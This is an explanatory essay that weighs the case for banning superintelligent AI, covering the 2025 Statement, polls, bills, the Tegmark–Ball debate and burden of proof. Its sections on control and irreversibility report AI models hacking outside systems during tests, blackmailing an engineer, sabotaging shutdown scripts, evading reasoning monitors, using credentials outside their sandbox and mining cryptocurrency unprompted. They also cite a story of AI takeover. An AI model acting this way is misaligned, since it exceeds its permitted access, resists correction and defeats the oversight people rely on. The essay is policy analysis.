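# Arguments for and against a ban on building superintelligence, and who bears the burden of proof

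## What a ban on superintelligence would prohibit and who has proposed one

A ban on superintelligence would make it illegal to build artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds human ability. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, brought this demand to a wide public in October 2025 with an open letter, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Bills in the United States and the United Kingdom now propose such a ban, as Perrigo reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Supporters fear that people would lose control of such systems and that humanity could go extinct as a result. Opponents doubt that a law could define what it bans, and they worry about the power a government would need to enforce it.

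### Superintelligence, human-level AI and present AI

The Statement describes superintelligence, or ASI for artificial superintelligence, as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The system would have to beat even the best people at nearly every kind of mental work. Jeffrey Ladish, who signed the Statement, said this includes persuasion, hacking, research and politics as well as mathematics and code. A program that could prove theorems better than any living mathematician but could not run a company would not qualify.

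Human-level AI, usually called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is one step below superintelligence. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) explained the difference to ordinary survey respondents. Its "expert-level AI" performs as well as skilled professionals across a wide range of tasks. It can carry out a research project from start to finish, diagnose illness as well as a specialist, and learn new skills on its own. Its "superhuman AI" far exceeds the best human at virtually every cognitive task, and can outmaneuver human organizations and design AI systems more capable than itself.

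People already dispute whether present systems have reached the lower of these two lines. When OpenAI released its Astra model on September 3, 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. The higher line is blurred by loose use of the word "superintelligence". The News International's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban superintelligent AI, create federal AI agency* (2026) noted that President Trump announced at the United Nations in September 2026 that he would rename AI "superintelligence", a usage that would include every chatbot. In the Future of Life Institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) wrote of AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. That is a much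 lower threshold than "essentially all", so a ban that used it would apply sooner.

A ban of this kind is not a ban on AI in general. The institute wants work to continue on controllable tools for health, energy and education. What it wants to forbid is *development*, so a company could break the law while training a model, even if it never meant to release it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, drew out a consequence that is easy to miss: many of the Statement's loudest critics think superintelligence is years away, and if they are right, a reasonable version of the ban would hardly touch AI development in the meantime. (Whether a real law would be that reasonable is one of the things the two sides disagree about.)

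### The Statement of October 2025

The institute launched the Statement on October 22, 2025, and Nolan (2025) reported it the same day in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*. Apart from a short preamble, the Statement is one sentence long. The signers "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would stay in place until two conditions are met. Scientists would have to agree broadly that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public would have to give strong support. The text does not specify who would certify the consensus or how much public support would count as strong.

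This makes it a conditional prohibition, which stays in force until stated conditions are met. But Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who signed it, told the institute that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. His reading is milder than the text, because a company can usually go ahead once it has taken required safety measures. Under the Statement, even a company with a perfect safety record would still have to wait for the public to agree.

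The range of signatories drew as much attention as the wording. They include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two founders of modern AI, and five Nobel laureates. Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, signed, as did Steve Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck from the American right. Other signatories include evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope on AI, Prince Harry and Meghan, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta did not sign, according to Stephen's Lighthouse's *Open letter demands halt to superintelligence development*, but one OpenAI employee, Leo Gao, did.

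The number of people who have signed the Statement is uncertain. Mowshowitz counted 32,214 signatures soon after the launch, and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, later put the total above 50,000. The Statement's own site gives 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, while the Future of Life Institute's list of open letters gives 134,015. Neither of the last two figures is dated, so the gap may be due to growth over time or to different ways of counting. The lower figure is safer to quote because it appears next to the text that people signed and accounts for the Ekō names.

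Two letters from 2023 preceded the 2025 statement, and people often confuse the three. In March 2023 the same institute asked for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Fortune (2023) counted 1,100 prominent signers, including Elon Musk and Wozniak. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. It requested no particular action, which may be why Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind could all sign it. The 2025 signers ask for a ban with no end date on a system that does not yet exist, whereas the pause letter would have stopped work already under way for a fixed time.

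### What the poll found

The Future of Life Institute published a poll alongside the Statement. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% wanted superhuman AI either delayed until it is shown to be safe and under control, or never built. Only 5% wanted it "as quickly as possible".

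The 64% combines two answers that imply different laws. Thirty percent of respondents chose "never", and the other 34% or so would allow superhuman AI after proof of safety, which is close to the Statement's first condition. Of the rest, the pollsters classed 16% as ambiguous and 16% as "bought in", meaning they would let development run through normal business processes or go as fast as possible.

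Max Tegmark, the institute's president, cited the same survey when he said in the press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He appears to have subtracted the 5% who favored full speed from 100%. If so, his figure counts everyone who was ambiguous or unsure as an opponent of a race. It also counts the roughly 11% who were content with normal business processes, even though the institute itself describes the companies' normal business as "racing". The survey supports the claim that 64% favor holding back, but not that 95% oppose a race.

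Before respondents answered, the pollsters told them that proponents see enormous benefits, that critics see extreme risks, and that many researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks. That last statement may account for some of the caution. Ignorance does not explain the result, since 72% of people who scored high on a quiz about what AI can already do were against development under current conditions, compared with 49% of low scorers. By contrast, 46% of those who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert supported unrestricted development.

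In a later poll, conducted in June 2026, the AI Policy Institute (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters about competing approaches to oversight. A majority backed measures for safe deployment over either an outright ban or no rules at all. This is compatible with the earlier result, because many people who say "not until it is safe" may well think of that as regulation and not choose the word "ban" when a pollster offers something milder.

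### Four kinds of proposal

Calls for a ban differ mainly in how much they commit anyone to. A **statement of principle** sets out a goal and binds nobody. One example is the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, hosted at Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*. The declaration lists a halt to the superintelligence race among broader principles such as an off-switch for powerful systems. It borrows the Statement's two conditions almost word for word, so it is hard to separate from the next kind of call.

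A **conditional prohibition** specifies what is forbidden and the conditions under which it would become legal again. The 2025 Statement is the main example, though it only calls for a prohibition and leaves the legal drafting to others.

A national statute has to supply the legal definition, agency and penalties that the Statement leaves out. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until federal safety rules exist (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). The British counterpart, Alex Sobel's bill, has the support of more than 70 members across both houses of Parliament, but the government opposes it (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026).

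A **treaty limiting computing power** would restrict an ingredient of AI, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity far more easily than they can measure intelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies extinction risk from AI, has drafted an agreement that would cap the computation anyone may use to train a model. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, argued publicly for a ban in April 2026, as Owens Pierre reported in *AI Safety Expert Argues Superintelligence Should be Banned* (2026).

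Many calls for restraint belong to none of these. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to help build the means for a slowdown. A group of online creators gathered signatures in 2026 for Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, which calls for a global slowdown by international agreement. Someone can want AI development to slow down without wanting any kind of AI to be illegal, so citing these people as supporters of a ban overstates its support.

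### The main disputants

Tegmark, the ban's best-known advocate, is a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. His chief opponent, Dean Ball, helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan as a White House adviser. Ball criticized the Statement on the day it appeared for offering no workable way to enforce a ban. He is now head of strategic futures at OpenAI, which has a stake in the outcome, though he made his best-known objections before he worked there. He has also attacked the AI industry's assumption that AI will inevitably displace people from running society, in an October 2026 Harvard lecture that The Harvard Crimson covered in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

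Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building superintelligence would kill everyone. Yudkowsky once championed superintelligence but later reversed his position, according to Mindplex's *An extropian festival*. Soares backed the Statement, though he would have worded it differently. Andrea Miotti leads ControlAI, the campaign group that published the British lawmakers' letter in support of Sobel's bill. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), he argues that governments should legislate now instead of "waiting for another warning shot". Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, answered Ball's criticism by defending the practice of agreeing on an aim before drafting the policy.

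Tegmark and Ball debated the ban in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025), an episode of the podcast Doom Debates released on November 21. The host, Liron Shapira, took the question directly from the Statement, including its conditions. Tegmark repeated the 95% figure. Ball conceded that the laws of physics do not rule out dangerous AI, but he thought such systems were less likely than Tegmark did and that trying to ban them would carry its own dangers.

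### The tests for a proposal

A proposal can do well on some of these questions and still fail on another:

1. Are the premises true? The case needs superintelligence to be possible, dangerous and beyond anyone's present ability to control, and it needs a ban to make things better.
2. How likely must the catastrophe be, and on what evidence, before a ban is justified?
3. Who has to make the case? If neither builders nor opponents can prove their point, one side loses by default.
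4. Can a statute define superintelligence so that it catches the dangerous systems and spares the useful ones?
5. Do supporters owe a worked-out plan before they ask for a ban, or can the plan come later?
6. Who would gain power under the ban, and who would bear its costs?
7. Could governments detect violations and stop them, including in countries that never agreed to the ban?

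## The case for a ban, premise by premise

The argument for banning superintelligence has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Building superintelligence is possible, and companies are trying to do it.
2. Nobody knows how to control such a system.
3. People could not undo a loss of control, so they could not learn from the accident.
4. Competition keeps any one company or country from holding back.
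5. Governments should therefore prohibit superintelligence until someone shows how to control it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, argues for MIRI's draft treaty in nearly this order. Yudkowsky and Soares predict extinction only if superintelligence is built with methods and understanding anything like today's. They reason that developers can't choose the goals of the systems they train, and that a capable enough system would pursue whatever goals it ended up with at humanity's expense. People could die as a side effect. Because the claim is conditional, it could be true whether superintelligence comes in three years or never.

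Some of the premises depend on others. Lack of control matters only if someone can build a superintelligence. Irreversibility depends on both of those claims, and also on the system being strong enough to resist correction. It is the reason for a ban rather than ordinary regulation, because if people could recover from a failure, control would be an engineering problem like those that courts and safety agencies already handle. The claim about competition is separate from the technical ones and explains why supporters want a law instead of asking companies for restraint. The conclusion needs all four premises, plus the unlisted assumption that a ban would leave the world safer than no ban.

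### Building it is possible, and companies are trying

The two best-known disputants mostly agree here. In the debate that Shapira hosted, Tegmark described the brain as a biological computer and said that no law of physics stops anyone from building a better one. Ball, in *2023*, an essay he published in 2026, expects people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, and strongly suspects they will do it within a decade. (He defines intelligence as the ability to find patterns in data, which asks for less than the Statement's definition does.)

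AI systems have recently solved problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026). Seven weeks later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem (Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, November 2026). An internal OpenAI model also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids (Alexander, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, 2026).

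Mathematics is a favorable case for AI, though, because a computer can check the answer. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between what AI achieves on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. Superintelligence would require AI to do as well on open-ended tasks as on checkable ones.

Supporters of a ban pay most attention to AI research itself because they fear recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems with little or no human input. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its Claude models had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and the estimate relies on ratings by the company's own models. OpenAI, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), estimated that its agents completed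 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They completed only 25% when the task was writing code that serves models to users. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but the company found no significant speed-up in its own progress.

Ball doubts that such a loop would run away. He told Tegmark that every general-purpose technology feeds on itself, since people use iron to make better iron and computers to make better computers, and none of these loops has ever exploded. Tegmark accepted the history but replied that people were part of every one of those loops and set the pace. A nuclear chain reaction, which has no people in it, is over almost at once. Tegmark is right that a record of loops with people in them is weak evidence about loops without them.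 But the 2026 figures also describe loops with people in them (at DeepMind about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute), so nobody has yet observed the loop without people that worries him.

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, rejects the whole premise in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, subtitled "You can't ban something that doesn't exist." This is weak as a point about law, because a legislature can forbid an attempt. Several countries outlawed human reproductive cloning before anyone had cloned a human. If superintelligence turns out to be impossible, the ban's harm is the useful research it stops by mistake, and how much it stops depends on how the law defines its target.

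Kaplan also argues that improvement always levels off. His example is a web browser that cuts the wait for a page from ten seconds to one and then to a tenth of a second, but can never deliver the page before the user asks for it. Even so, the browser becomes a hundred times faster before it reaches that limit. Alexander also accepts that progress will level off somewhere, but he sees no compelling reason to expect the plateau just below human ability.

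A more philosophical objection is that intelligence can't be measured on a scale. Kaplan compares it to beauty or virtue, which are also matters of judgment. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Alexander quotes, calls any intelligent system a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and says that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that his argument doesn't need a more refined concept of intelligence than that. The systems that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in either. Alexander also lists occasions in 2019, 2022 and 2023 when Pinker doubted that AI would get much better, each followed by a much better model.

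Pinker's forecasting record does not refute his account of the mind. But the case for a ban does not depend on intelligence being a single quantity. The Statement defines superintelligence by the tasks at which it would outperform people, and a system made of separate mechanisms could meet that definition.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan raise an objection that the points above don't answer. They call AI transformative and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on what AI can do, which would give society time to adapt. This is persuasive for hospitals, courts and most businesses. It is less persuasive for a system inside the company that made it, where its effects don't depend on adoption by slow institutions,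 and the most serious incidents of 2026 happened during tests.

### Nobody knows how to control it

Engineers train a modern AI system rather than write its behavior line by line. Training adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights, and nobody can give the system a goal by editing them, as Scher and colleagues explain. They add that developers have not solved much easier problems. Users can still coax models into producing material that the developers forbid, and models still exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users. Researchers are trying to understand models by reading their weights, but Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the team's newer tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

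Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) classed the behavior as misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The company found no attempt at concealment. The Harvard Crimson reported that hundreds of OpenAI test agents had hacked parts of Hugging Face, a platform for AI development, in July. Meta and Google also confirmed intrusions by their own models, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three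 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

Kaplan draws the opposite lesson from the Hugging Face case. OpenAI had switched off the relevant safeguards and told the model to look for ways to attack, and once free, the model finished its assignment and reported the results. He thinks that computers have only the goals people give them, and that a superintelligent one would wait for instructions. Newport, in *superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, blames negligence at OpenAI and expects more "cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

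Kaplan's description of the case may well be right, but it is not very reassuring. By his own account, the agents entered another company's systems because that helped them cheat on the evaluation. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires only that a capable system pursue an end by means its makers did not want, whether or not it wants freedom. Still, the incidents involved ordinary human mistakes that better-run tests would avoid, and no model tried to hide what it was doing in any of the four Anthropic cases. Supporters of a ban have to turn to staged experiments for signs of resistance to human control. *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, a reply to Ball's essay, cites safety tests in which models tried to blackmail an engineer and sabotaged scripts that would have shut them down.

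Tests are also becoming harder to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If a model suspects it is being tested, its good behavior is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Kaplan thinks people can check for themselves by reading a chatbot's displayed reasoning. But OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), that in some tests the model was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its displayed reasoning.

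There is also evidence of improvement. Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) that, in a deliberately weakened test environment, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its permitted area in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The drop looks like rapid learning from the summer's failures, but it may also be partly because the model suspected it was being tested. Its output mentioned this suspicion more often than that of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its real-world behavior harder to predict.

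Ball is more hopeful about alignment, which means getting a system to follow a given set of values reliably. He compares it to a car's powertrain rather than its airbag, because customers will not delegate work to a model whose judgment they cannot trust, so companies have a commercial reason to align their models. He expects people to muddle through with steady improvements, without ever "solving" the problem. *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously* replies that markets reward what a company can demonstrate to a customer, such as a model's refusal to help with a weapon. Nobody can yet demonstrate that a model shares its makers' values, rather than just behaving well while they watch.

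Ball concedes much of this. He imagines a future "Claude 10" so embedded in infrastructure that people can hardly picture life without it, and a Claude 11 that learns from its training data how dependent people have become. He writes that "we do not know" how much harder alignment would then be.

Axios reported on November 24, 2026 (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*) that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer think their companies' strongest internal models are safe to release, and that these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the insiders think the problem can be fixed, and others want training to stop. "Many" doesn't specify how many employees hold this view, and the public cannot inspect the tests. But if Axios is right, the doubt about control already applies to existing models, which fall short of superintelligence.

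### People could not undo a loss of control

Safety law usually follows accidents. Governments required seat belts and speed limits after people had died in cars. Tegmark thinks this was the right way to handle cars, and fire before them. He told Ball that it stops working once a technology is so powerful that even one mistake is too many, which is why nobody is allowed to buy a hydrogen bomb. He cited calculations that about 1% of Americans would survive even the worst nuclear war with Russia. If people lost control of superintelligence, he said, there might be nobody left to pass safety laws afterward.

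When Ball said that the courts could hold a reckless developer liable, Tegmark asked who would collect the damages after human extinction. Ball agreed that liability does not help in that case, and that it works badly for any disaster whose cost exceeds what the largest company could pay. He also agreed that such risks are a classic reason for government to act in advance, but he denies that extinction is a realistic risk.

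His reason is that intelligence is "neither omniscience nor omnipotence". Suppose someone shows a superintelligence a map of a dry planet that is about to gain rain, and asks exactly where every river and lake will lie in fifty years. Ball thinks no amount of intelligence would get the answer faster than waiting fifty years. Most knowledge about complicated systems comes from trying things out, which takes time and money, and some of it exists only in the shared habits of organizations such as the chipmaker TSMC. From this Ball concludes that even a hostile AI with no safeguards would fail to take over the world. It would need capital and secrets it could not deduce, it would have to deal with systems it could not predict, and it would keep running into human oversight. He relies on the combination of these obstacles more than on any one of them. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence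 Is Not Omniscience*, had earlier questioned the assumption that a superintelligence's power would be practically unbounded.

Yudkowsky has described a superintelligence that goes almost overnight from present knowledge to machines that build things molecule by molecule. Ball writes that he would support banning AI development too if he believed this was possible.

*It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously* grants that superintelligence would not be omniscient and objects that Ball has set the bar too high. People reshape the world without predicting it perfectly, and a dangerous system would only have to do so better than they do. The essay then takes up his obstacles one by one:

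- On capital, an experimental agent from researchers affiliated with Alibaba began mining cryptocurrency during training, although nobody had told it to.
- On secrets, nine TSMC engineers were caught in 2025 photographing confidential chip designs, and in a 2026 survey 48% of employees admitted to putting sensitive company or customer information into chatbots.
- On oversight, present systems already fool people regularly, and the people in charge might not know what they were dealing with.

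The essay also calculates that 10,000 copies of a system, each thinking ten times as fast as a person, would do 100,000 days of human work in a day, or about 274 years' worth.

The sum does not answer Ball's point, because those would be 274 years of thinking, and the experiments would still take just as long. Nor does a list of ways past each obstacle show that one system could get past all of them together, which was the subject of Ball's claim. The better answer to him comes from his own essay. An AI that already runs much of the infrastructure, as his Claude 10 does, has access to money and secrets because people gave it access, and most of the oversight he relies on is gone by then. *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote, tells such a story. Its AI kills people only after gaining their trust and spreading its factories across the world. The story may be unlikely, and Pinker (2026),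 in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes its ending as an example of what he finds incredible, but it does not require an AI that can predict rivers.

Ball would say that people will notice trouble long before that point, and so far they have. Anthropic investigated its incidents, and the next version of the model did better in tests. Early failures are useful because the systems involved are too weak to prevent their own correction. The premise that society cannot learn from AI accidents is therefore defensible only in a narrower form. Society can learn from them until a system is able to resist correction, and nobody can say in advance where that point lies.

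### Competition keeps anyone from holding back alone

The leaders of the AI companies have warned of disaster. Scher and colleagues quote Altman calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and note that Musk has suggested he takes part because it would happen without him. Scher and colleagues see a collective action problem in which each company might prefer that nobody built superintelligence, but would rather be first if somebody is going to build it. Countries face the same problem. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in perhaps six months.

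Ball trusts the companies more. He told Tegmark that if a model seemed capable of overthrowing the US government, he did not think any of the leading companies would release it, and they would probably call the government. Tegmark replied that the makers of thalidomide, the morning-sickness drug that caused severe birth defects, would not have sold it either if they had known. Later events partly support both of them. Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than those they sell, so competition has not forced them to release everything. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it may slow down or hold back. But withholding a finished model is different from not building it, and Anthropic itself said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

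Supporters of a ban do not agree among themselves on this premise. Scher and colleagues think a halt must cover every country, since the less cautious would simply carry on. Tegmark says that two different races are under way. One is for economic and military dominance, and countries can win it with controllable tools. The other is to release superintelligence before anyone can control it, which he calls a "suicide race" that no government has reason to enter. He expects China's leaders to stop their own companies because they do not want to lose power to a machine. If he is right, competition is a weaker trap than the argument supposes, and a national ban could make sense even without a treaty. (Whether rivals would in fact comply is a question about enforcement.)

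### What the risk estimates can and cannot show

People often reduce this argument to a single number, the probability of doom or "P(doom)". The term became widely known in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on social media that he thought there was a greater than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. Shendruk (2026) quoted the post in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, then restated it as a forecast for 2030, about six years earlier than Hubinger's deadline. Estimates change easily when people repeat them, so it helps to state what each person was asked.

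| Who | When and how | The outcome in question | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents at top AI conferences | Survey, 2023 | An "extremely bad" result, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at all tasks | 38% of them said at least 10% |
| Bengio | Public remark, 2023 | It "turns out catastrophic" | 20% |
| Amodei | Public remark | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilization | 10–25% |
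| Hubinger | Social media post, September 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | More than 10% |
| Alexander | Blog posts | AI wipes out humanity | Between one in five and one in three |
| Tegmark | Debate, November 2025 | People lose control, if companies may launch superintelligence without regulation | More than 90% |
| Ball | The same debate | AI takes over and kills large numbers of people | About 0.01% |

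The first three rows come from Scher and colleagues, and Alexander's range comes from Pinker. The survey is dated because its respondents answered before nearly all the evidence described above existed.

Tegmark's figure is about 9,000 times Ball's, partly because they were answering different questions. Tegmark was estimating the chance of losing control in a world where anyone may legally launch a superintelligence, whereas Ball was estimating the chance of mass killing in whatever future he thinks likely, which may not include a superintelligence. Tegmark could also cite a calculation he had made with three graduate students at MIT. They studied a popular plan for control, in which people use weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones in stages, and found that it failed 92% of the time in their most optimistic scenario. That result is evidence against one plan, and treating it as a forecast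 requires assuming that nobody finds a better plan and that somebody goes ahead anyway.

Several writers think nobody should publish probabilities for existential risk from AI. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that giving a probability implies expertise nobody has, because there has been no AI-caused extinction to study and no field has a record of predicting one. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, suggests that people make up a number because the real question has too many parts to consider at once. Pinker calls Alexander's estimates "moods with decimal points", a phrase for which Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, awards him a point.

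They are right that these figures are not measurements, and nobody should average them as if they were. But the lack of data undermines low estimates as much as high ones. Ball's 0.01% is based on no more observed cases than Tegmark's 90%, and Ball himself said that an honest person cannot put the risk at zero. The estimates show only that serious concern is common among people who build AI, including some whose companies profit from it, and that well-informed people disagree enormously.

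Some respond to that disagreement by declining to pick a number. The Fields medalist Timothy Gowers writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that he agreed to advise a new institute for AI safety because he does not know how worried he ought to be. The institute's founder, Jacob Tsimerman, had announced that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety immediately after receiving a Fields Medal.

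A high estimate of the danger does not commit anyone to a ban, either. Alexander thinks AI may well kill everyone and Pinker finds the idea far-fetched, but according to Robbins both want regulation rather than a prohibition. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) can see a case for a temporary pause, perhaps for years, until people know more about regulation and alignment, but he rejects a permanent ban by one country. Besides showing that superintelligence is dangerous, a supporter of a ban has to show that milder measures would fail and that the danger outweighs the harm from delay.

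### Grounds that do not need extinction

Many people signed the Statement for reasons that have little to do with extinction. Tegmark, who spoke to many of the first signers, described their motives in the debate with Ball. Mullen, the former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, saw loss of control as a threat to national security, whether the government falls to a foreign power or to a machine. Sanders and Bannon both feared that superintelligence would make workers obsolete and leave them dependent on handouts. Conservatives dislike handouts from the state, while Sanders dislikes handouts from a few technology companies with unprecedented power. Religious leaders objected on grounds of human dignity, and some asked why they should help atheists build a new god. The Statement's second condition adds the democratic objection that nobody has asked the public. Most people in the institute's poll wanted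 superhuman AI delayed or never built.

Suppose researchers could make a superintelligence do exactly what its owner wanted. Mullen's worry about a machine overthrowing the government would mostly disappear, though somebody could still order it to do so. The worry about work would grow, since a reliable machine is a better substitute for an employee than an unreliable one. The worry about power would also grow, because an obedient superintelligence would give its owner an advantage over everyone else that an uncontrollable one would not. The objection from dignity would hardly change, because it does not depend on the machine misbehaving. The demand for consent would remain until the public agreed, and it is the only one of these objections that a vote could remove.

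Scher and colleagues also cite war, mass surveillance and the misuse of AI by criminals and terrorists, and say a halt would help with these too. Keeping control of the AI would not solve these problems, because people would be giving the orders. But they think humanity could probably survive such disasters, so their case still rests on loss of control.

Loss of work is a weak ground for banning superintelligence in particular, because AI at the level of a skilled professional could replace a great many workers and such a ban would allow it. The evidence of job loss so far is also mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young…* (August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. According to The Harvard Crimson, Ball said in his Harvard lecture that anyone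 who had heard a description of today's AI five or ten years ago would have predicted far more joblessness than there is. That is a fair warning against confident forecasts, but it concerns systems that still leave people plenty to do, and superintelligence might not.

The argument from power better fits a ban on superintelligence, since the advantage would be greatest at that level, though a ban would also give somebody the power to enforce it. On dignity, Ball is closer to the religious signers than his opposition to a ban suggests. He told the Harvard audience, "I reject the forfeiture of human primacy," and admitted that if companies run by AI began to beat those run by people, many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned. But he thinks people can keep that primacy by using AI to extend their own abilities, and that a ban is the wrong way to defend it.

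The argument from consent supports a conditional ban better than a permanent one. If the public has a right to decide whether anyone builds superintelligence, it has a right to say yes. A statute that forbids superintelligence forever, as the Sanders and Casar bill would, needs a further reason why today's public should bind a later one.

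## What a burden of proof is, and how much risk would justify a ban

Informed people put the danger from superintelligence anywhere from about 0.01% to more than 90%, and no experiment can show who is right before somebody builds it. Governments may therefore have to decide before either side has proof. A burden of proof is a rule for deciding in that situation. The side that bears it loses unless it makes its case, and the position that wins by default is called the presumption.

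### Presumption and proof

Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century archbishop and logician, brought the terms "presumption" and "burden of proof" from the law into the general study of argument. Most modern theories still start from his, as Godden and Walton (2007) note in *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation*. For Whately, a presumption in favor of a position meant that the position stood until somebody gave a sufficient reason against it. It did not make the position more probable, so a juror can presume that a defendant is innocent while suspecting that he is guilty. Whately extended the idea to property owners, prevailing opinions and every existing institution.

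On Whately's account, a ban starts with two disadvantages. Companies may legally build superintelligence today, so a ban is a change. It is also a restriction, and Whately thought that every restriction is an evil in itself, which its defenders must show to be necessary. Once a ban had passed, the presumption against change would favor keeping it, while the presumption against restrictions would still count against it. Kauffeld (2002), in *The Ordinary Practice Of Presuming And Presumption*, illustrates Whately's idea with a ban on testing nuclear weapons. If the test ban is established policy, people may presume that it is satisfactory until its opponents show otherwise. Passing a ban would therefore shift this burden to its opponents even if the evidence had not changed. Whately offered only common sense for deciding which presumption is stronger.

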